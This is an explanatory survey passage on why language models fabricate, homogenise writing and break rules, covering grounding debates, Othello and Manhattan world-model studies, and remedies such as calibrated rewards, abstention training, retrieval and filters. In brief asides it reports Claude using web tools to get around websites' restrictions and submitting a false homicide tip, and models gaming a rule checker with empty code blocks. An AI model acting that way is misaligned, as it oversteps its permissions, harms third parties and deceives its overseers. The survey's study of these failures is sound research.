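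*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that researchers have proved variety eventually disappears if model-written text replaces all the earlier data in each generation. Adding the model-written text to the original human text instead can keep the process stable. Complete collapse is unlikely because developers still have the older text, but rare ideas could become a smaller share of the training data as model-written text accumulates.

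### What happens to people's writing?

People who write with a model can also end up writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the main experiments. Padmakumar and He found that different people's essays were less diverse when written with a model trained to follow instructions. *PersonaMail* (2026) identifies the model as InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and reports that the vocabulary and ideas became less varied. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made stories individually better but more similar to one another.

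Brainstorming with a model has a similar effect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas overlapped more. A writer is unlikely to notice this, because the overlap appears only when someone compares several people's work. Using different companies' models may not solve the problem, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that style converges even then.

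These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, but most of them used models that are now old, on short tasks the researchers chose. Evidence from everyday writing is broader but less direct. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes how Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models preserve a text's core content but make the writing more uniform and less complex.

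Research abstracts also seem to be losing traces of their authors' native languages. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces in abstracts written since language models became common. When the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts, the traces weakened further, even in the recent ones. This drop was larger than the difference between older and recent abstracts. The researchers treat it as an upper limit on models' current effect on abstracts, because many authors don't use a model and those who do seldom have it rewrite the whole abstract.

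## Are these failures caused by a lack of contact with the world?

Rare facts, scoring rules and narrow training examples each explain some of the failures, but some critics think there is a deeper cause, which is that language models learned words from other words. Because the models have never seen a river or needed to get a car to a car wash, they argue, the models cannot tell a true sentence from one that merely sounds true. If the critics are right, better data and fairer scoring can make the failures rarer but cannot remove this cause.

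### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known version of the argument is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

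The octopus manages small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer, because nothing in the earlier messages helps. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a similar request, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

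Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what someone intends to communicate with it. Understanding means working out i from e. They argue that a learner that sees only text cannot learn to do this, however much it reads, because text contains only the expressions. Similarly, they argue that a model trained on Java programs without their inputs or outputs could not learn what the programs do.

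Strictly, Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text, which includes base models but not assistants that have been through post-training. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from additional data, such as photographs or the tests programmers write for their code.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they expect fluent text to have an intention behind it, which helps explain why invented citations are convincing. Researchers can test the paper's further claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world.

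A related argument uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. On this view, a chatbot's true and false answers come from the same process, which is aimed only at producing plausible text. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit by answering a factual question without first assessing the answer, but argues that suitable guardrails can prevent it. The consistency check that reduced errors on SimpleQA is a crude guardrail of this kind.

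### Can scoring supply what is missing?

Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that better scoring cannot stop fabrication because language models lack grounding. In their account, a model associates "Socrates" with "Plato" and "Athens" because the words appear together. Where the training text is sparse, the pattern is weaker, but nothing marks the fact as missing, so the model fills the gap with something plausible. "I don't know" is also a learned phrase. Rewards can make it more common, but they can't give the model a way to determine when it is true.

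This goes too far, because some models' internal activity carries information about whether an answer will be right, though the evidence varies between models. Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle doesn't settle the matter either, because it would have blocked false answers about US rivers or philosophers just as well if a person or a random draw had produced them. Its database consists of symbols that people entered. The system was reliable because that record was accurate and the rule for using it was strict, and neither requires the checker to have any contact with the world.

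### Can a model's words be about anything?

Some philosophers reply that a word can refer to something its user has never encountered. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants walking through sand and happening to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They then imagine a student called Luke texting the same sentence to a friend after reading it in a short article, his only source on the mathematician Peano. The ants' pattern is not about anyone, but Luke's message is about Peano, and is false because Gödel proved the result. Luke can refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about him is wrong, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

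A model trained on the same article might inherit the same link. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, because a sceptic can deny that a model belongs to the community or intends to use names as others do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that generated words can refer in much the same way as words in a copy, because the original text caused them. On this view, even a crude program that reproduces long word sequences would write meaningful sentences.

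But if reference is this easy, it cannot prevent fabrication. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, and these are false statements about him only if the name refers to him. A model that constantly fabricates and one that never does could both use words that refer, so reference cannot explain the difference between them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set a higher standard for a model's internal states. Under this standard, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and training preserved it for that reason. A state can meet the first condition indirectly, through text written by people who live in the world. They argue that training for factual accuracy can meet the second. On their account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. They do not claim that models understand language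 or have any conception of truth. Preference training does not select only for accuracy, since it sometimes rewards a false answer, as with the ketchup smoothie.

A link between a name and its bearer also doesn't determine which facts a model will connect with the name. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that an account of reference must explain how a model selects among these associations in context. Claude 3.5 Haiku made an error in this selection when it credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper.

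Scepticism about grounding remains common. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models borrow the connection people have made between words and things, and that they can lose some of it by hallucinating but cannot add to it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that patterns among words match patterns among things well enough to give a model's words meaning. The match is imperfect, though, partly because people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that nearly all dogs have four legs.

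People may also rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash, so learning from text is a plausible cause of the walk-or-drive errors. But such errors are not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time it was necessary in the paired questions.

### Worlds learned from sequences

Experiments with small, closed worlds can test whether a model trained only on sequences represents the process that produced them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model on the move lists of 20 million Othello games, without showing it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

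A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% when the probe was applied to an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity to change the colour it encoded for one disc. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that the model was using this information.

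This last step matters because a probe can compute the information it is meant to find in the model. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that a decoder recovered the state of simple stories with 98.1% accuracy from a language model's internal activity. The decoder did just as well, at 98.5%, when given only the embeddings of individual words, which carry no context, because it could keep track of events itself.

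Legal moves alone are also weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan and found that nearly all of the predicted turns were legal. But the street map they reconstructed from the output included impossible streets, and the models handled detours badly, so they concluded that the models had not learned the real map.

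*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map inside one of these models. The researchers could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the position represented inside the model, its next move fitted the new position, so the model was using the map.

The model still took a non-existent street on 8.5% of long test rides, and on 25.6% of rides where the researchers kept forcing it off its route. Its representations of the 4,516 intersections overlap, an example of superposition. When the taxi is far from its destination on an unusual route, the signal for its position weakens, and the model can confuse one intersection with another. Removing the interference caused by this overlap reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63–90%, depending on the type of error.

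Inventing a street is a simple kind of fabrication, and the model did it even though it had learned the real streets. This is evidence that a model can fabricate even when it has a world model, and it fits the finding that large language models store many facts they fail to recall. But Manhattan's streets are a small, fixed system, and the training directions contained no false turns, whereas text about people and events is incomplete and sometimes wrong. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes the evidence for internal world models as inconsistent across domains, so success with a map does not show that a chatbot has an equally good model of medicine or law.

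### Proofs that nobody had written

In autumn 2026, AI models proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. This is evidence against the strongest version of the imitation claim, that a model can only rearrange what people have already written. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two similar-looking formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants stay fairly easy to compute as the square grows, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the square's size.

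OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The models could not have copied these proofs, because the proofs did not yet exist. The proofs could be called rearrangements of known ideas, but so could most human mathematics, and "rearrangement" in that sense does not explain why models fail. The models first learned from human text, but that training did not confine them to repeating it. They were also trained further, so the proofs do not refute Bender and Koller's narrower claim about text prediction alone.

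Mathematics suits this kind of discovery because a program can check the result. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture have versions in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Lean rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks, so a checker can be used in training to reward valid proofs and not persuasive wording. It can also find a rare correct proof among thousands of failures, which a person would otherwise have to do. If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct proof (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

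The same model can make errors even in mathematics. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems given to the model.

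Most prose cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Adam Kalai's birthday cannot be derived from axioms, and no program can certify that a short story is original. Lean cannot certify originality either, since it accepts a proof copied from a textbook as well as a new one. The proofs show that a model can go beyond its training text, but they do not make its unchecked statements about people or events more reliable.

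### What should happen when a model has sources?

The competing explanations can be compared by asking what should happen when a model receives a relevant document:

| Main cause of fabrication | If the document contains the answer | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the world | Little improvement, since the document is only more text | The model fills the gap with something plausible |
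| Facts missing or hard to recall | Most errors disappear | Errors remain |
| Rewards for answering | Most errors disappear | The model often guesses, but different rewards can change this |

Hu and colleagues asked models questions that required combining facts about two scientists. The errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, even though the profiles were only text. Defenders of the first view could say that a model can copy an answer from a document without understanding it, but they should then expect errors when the task requires combining facts, as these questions did.

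Web search helped less on *HalluHard*, but some of the remaining errors may come from the search itself, so they do not clearly support one explanation over another.

Models sometimes invent an answer when the real one is missing, but the small models that Nguyen and colleagues studied declined most unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues made some models refuse far more often by rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable problems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rewards cannot teach a model when to abstain.

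Contact with the world still matters as a source of new information. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They argue that his words could refer to things outside the chamber. But he would not know that a voting deadline had changed last week unless someone told him, and neither would a model without search.

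Cameras and robot bodies can supply other kinds of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links images and movements to success at a task. Such training may help a model predict whether a cup will fall, but it won't teach the model who wrote a particular paper.

A lack of contact with the world explains derivative and rule-breaking outputs less well than fabricated ones. Base models have no more contact with the world than the assistants built from them, yet they write more varied stories. A model can exceed a 50-word limit without being wrong about anything outside the text. Web tools let agents act on the world directly, but Claude used such tools to get around websites' restrictions.

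## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

Developers can make a model fabricate less without giving it a camera or a body. They can change what training rewards, give the model documents to work from, or check its output before a user sees it. These changes can also make the model decline questions it could answer correctly, cost more to run, or write less useful text, so a fall in errors alone does not show that a remedy is worth using.

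### Rewarding honest confidence

Standard reinforcement learning gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right:

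| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |

Stating an honest 40% confidence earns the most. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic score in place of the Brier score wouldn't always reward this choice. An honest 40% would earn −0.27 on average, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0.

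Damani and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. In two thirds of cases they had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared the result with the same model trained only for correctness:

| | Correctness only | Correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
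| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Tokens per response on similar questions | 92 | 249 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The new reward hardly affected accuracy, but calibration error was still about 21 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds of question. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers. Its responses were longer because it wrote out an analysis of its own uncertainty. Leaving out this analysis cut responses to 113 tokens but raised calibration error on familiar kinds of question to 9 percentage points.

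A well-calibrated model still gives false answers if it answers every question, so someone has to choose a confidence level below which the system replies "I don't know".

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group consists of one invented answer and one "I don't know", a reward that only distinguishes correct answers from all other responses scores both the same, so the model does not learn to prefer either. With three levels, the abstention scores above average and becomes more probable.

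A fixed reward of this kind can make a model too cautious. If a model seldom gets the right answer early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group pushes it towards abstaining. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap". Its own reward depends on whether any response in the group is correct. If one is, an abstention loses as many points as a wrong answer, and if none is, the abstention earns a point. Training also begins with a stage that mostly rewards correctness. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions:

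| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL's reward | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Training with KARL's reward produces 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than training for correctness only, but also almost 14 fewer correct ones. This is a clear improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but it may not be for a user who can easily check the answers.

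The same reward can also affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave 0.3 points for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% while it declined 41% of the questions, but Granite-3.3-2B declined all of them. For search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that adjusts during training. Declining earns more on questions the agent is unlikely to answer correctly, and less when the agent starts to decline too often.

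Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering even questions it knows. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on easy questions. The learning signal that could raise this tendency again contains the factor s(1 − s), where s is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when s is 50% but only about 0.001 when s is 0.1%, so a model that has almost stopped answering hardly learns to start again. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model contains the same factor, so it fades too.

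Che and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 500 questions that the model got right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%. A single run with a larger model took more than 6,000 steps to recover. They designed the mix of questions to trigger the collapse, so it may be rare with ordinary training data. Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse.

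Penalising errors more heavily can fail to make a model more cautious, because some common training methods rescale the rewards within each group of responses. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the rescaled penalty is the same whether the developer chose 1 point or 9. A model that seldom answers will therefore learn to answer when it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer wanted it to answer only when it was more than 90% sure.

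Che and colleagues recommend training the model as Damani and colleagues do, to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. They would give correctness more weight than Damani and colleagues' formula does. Under that formula, a model that is almost always wrong gains little by improving slightly, because p² is nearly flat close to zero. In their tests, Che and colleagues' approach increased both accuracy and the share of questions answered, but they read the model's confidence from its internal activity and did not test confidence stated in words.

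### Documents and web search

Retrieval means searching for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt, so that the model does not have to rely on what it remembers. Wei and colleagues tested it on four sets of factual questions. These are the average results:

| Model and training | Without documents: correct / wrong | With documents: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 22.7% / 61.4% | 38.6% / 46.5% |
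| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correctness only | 36.7% / 63.3% | 52.2% / 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-level reward | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

With documents, Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama also gave more correct answers, but no fewer wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often (8% of questions instead of 15%). Having relevant text may have made it more likely to answer even when the text did not contain a clear answer. Combining documents with the three-level reward led to far fewer errors than documents alone, but fewer correct answers than training for correctness.

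Errors remained most common on MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts. With documents but no extra training, Llama still got 73% of these questions wrong. Stronger models with web search do better, but the ones tested in *HalluHard* still fabricated in around 30% of cases. Retrieval also makes each answer slower and more expensive. Documents from the open web may be false or contain an attacker's instructions.

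### Catching a false answer before it appears

If a system can tell that an answer is probably false, it can withhold it without any change to the model. One sign is disagreement among repeated answers, which Kalai and colleagues' consistency check used. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines it with two other signs:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three answers that agree, P measures how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The system blocks any answer with S above 0.55.

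On 50 questions, this check reduced GPT-4o's unsupported answers from 30% to 18% without blocking answers to any of the ten answerable questions. It failed mainly when two supplied sources contradicted each other, letting through seven of the ten answers. The model had consistently used one of the sources, so its answers agreed with each other and matched the text. Even the lowest values of A, P and C in these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give an S of 0.54, just under the limit. A plain instruction to abstain stopped all the unsupported answers, but it also made GPT-4o decline one of the ten answerable questions. The test was small, and the models are now old. The check needs at least four responses for every question.

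Reading the model's internal activity takes less computation, since a probe can make its prediction before the model generates the first token of its answer. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) predicted false answers from Mistral 7B with an AUROC of 0.825 on simple factual prompts. AUROC does not measure how many errors a detector would catch in use. If the probe's scores for true and false answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true answers would catch only about half of the false ones.

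Probes also require access to the model's internals and a set of answers labelled true or false. A detector trained on one subject may work badly on another, as Vaddi and Vaddi found with neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that large sets of randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as carefully selected ones, which again suggests that the signal is spread widely through the network.

### Removing and blocking copies

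Repetition encourages memorisation, so one remedy is to remove duplicates before pretraining. A program can find identical documents by computing a short fingerprint for each one, but changing a single word changes the fingerprint. To find near-duplicates, the program can compare short word sequences. A 50-word passage contains 46 sequences of five words. Changing a word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions still share 41 of their 51 distinct sequences, or about 80%.

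Removing duplicates cannot prevent all copying. Models occasionally reproduce passages that appeared only a few times, and the text of a famous book can remain in the training data through thousands of reviews and essays that each quote different lines. Removing too many documents could also increase fabrication, since models recall facts better when many documents mention them. Developers can reduce this risk by removing only copies and keeping documents that state the same fact in different words.

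An output filter compares the model's output with a collection of protected works and blocks long matches. The memorized text stays in the model's weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

Filters that look only for exact matches also miss many copies. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Llama 1 13B was given the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. It had a 14% chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words, and chances of 15% and 7% of producing two slightly altered versions, so an exact filter would miss more copies of this passage than it caught. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but that of a near copy was above 85%.

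A filter can catch near copies by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the original, and blocking the output if the count is below a set limit. It cannot store every near copy, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change one or two tokens in a 50-token passage. A higher limit catches more copies but also blocks more legal boilerplate and stock phrases. Any filter of this kind may also block quotations that the user is entitled to make.

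### Getting more varied answers

Users can get more variety by asking for several answers in one response. If they send the same request five times, the model may give its most likely answer each time. In a single response, the earlier answers become part of the context, so the model can avoid repeating them. In verbalized sampling, a method Zhang and colleagues propose, the user also asks the model to give a probability for each answer. A program can then use these probabilities to choose an answer at random.

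The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many answers as possible to simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, a plain request to GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities. Adding probabilities to this request lowered coverage to 87.2%, and the original method's prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%. These tests measure how complete a list is, so they do not show whether the probabilities help a program choose from it. For stories, Springer and colleagues found that asking for several at once increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

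In May 2026, Springer and colleagues proposed a training method to preserve variety in a model's outputs. Before pretraining, a separate language model adds short tags to the training text, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure". The model being trained learns to write both the tags and the text. In post-training, each example consists of a prompt, tags and a response, but the loss is computed only on the response. The model therefore learns to write a good response for given tags without learning to prefer the narrow range of tags in the post-training data. When someone uses the model, it first writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

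For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the diversity score for stories was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags. The method recovered about 85% of the diversity lost in ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same (62.3%, against 62.4% with ordinary fine-tuning).

However, developers can't easily add the method to a finished model. In the 1-billion-parameter version, using tags only in post-training gave a score of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 without tags. Tagging the pretraining text also takes a lot of computing, and the model must generate extra tokens for every response. Variety doesn't guarantee good writing. One sample story opens with soaring crime and then "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

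Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. *PRISM* (2026) lists methods that give extra reward for rare outcomes or for answers that differ in meaning. Other methods replace the usual KL penalty with one that protects rare answers. The base model in the earlier example uses the river metaphor 60% of the time and the thief 40%. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is only 0.51 even if the thief disappears. The reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 3.5 when the thief's share falls to 0.003%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Che and colleagues point out that the reversed penalty would also prevent a complete collapse into abstention. But it protects everything the base model might write, including false statements.

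### Enforcing rules

Rules about format are the easiest to enforce, because a program can remove invalid tokens before the decoder picks one. If a rule banned "all" after "So long and thanks for", the program would set its probability to zero. The probabilities of "the", "your" and "that" would rise from 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to about 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. This method, called constrained decoding, can guarantee that a finished output is a valid date, for example, or a file that other software can read.

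The guarantee can make the content worse. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. If a program discarded invalid answers and tried again, 92% of the answers it kept would begin with B. Constrained decoding allows both openings, since each can lead to a valid answer, so 90% of its answers begin with A. After A, it usually has to force the model into a continuation to which the model gave a low probability.

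A required format can even cause fabrication. If a form requires a date of birth and has no option for "unknown", a model that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday has to invent one. Adding that option has no downside.

Some rules, such as an exact word count, apply to the whole text and are easier to check after it is written. A program can count the words or run the code, then request another answer if the check fails. Extra attempts helped in Vasileva's tests, but each one takes as much computation as the first.

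Developers can also use such programs to reward the model during training, as with the sample essay on aluminium cans that had to include certain words. The model then learns to satisfy the checker, which may not require following the rule, as the empty code blocks in Vasileva's tests show.

No simple program can check whether a summary is fair, an apology is tactful or a story is suitable for a child. It can detect invented facts only if it has a reliable record of the facts. Software can block an agent from making payments or visiting certain websites, but whether an action breaks a general rule against doing harm depends on what the action means to other people. A filter that allowed web forms would have allowed Claude's false homicide tip. Another language model can judge such cases, but it also makes mistakes, and a model trained to score well with it may learn to exploit them.

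### When one remedy undoes another

Making a model's most likely answers even more likely can reduce both errors and variety. In the earlier calculation, raising the odds of each answer to the fifth power increased the river metaphor's share from 60% to 88%. If the two answers were instead a correct date at 60% and a wrong one at 40%, the same change would cut errors from 40% to 12%. This helps with the date because only one answer is right, but it only makes the metaphors more repetitive. If the wrong date had been the more likely one, errors would have risen from 60% to 88%.

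Changes that increase variety can make a model less accurate. In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the weights that mattered more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise". In a task that asked for unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words fell from 25.5% to about 15% of the total. Human raters found the models' ideas for using everyday objects, which included hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba, more original but less useful.

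Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.1 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect the weights that mattered for MMLU questions, it fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights support both abilities, but acknowledge that the result may be due to how they selected the weights.

Detectors based on disagreement between a model's answers have a similar problem. Disagreement is a warning sign when a model gives three different birthdays for one person, but a novelist asking for plots wants the answers to differ. A system that blocked inconsistent answers to every kind of request would block the most varied stories.

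Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by using different settings for different tasks. They can also have a model write many varied drafts and a separate checker discard the bad ones. This second method works well for code and formal proofs, where the check is reliable. But if one draft in ten passes, the system has to write ten on average for each one it keeps.
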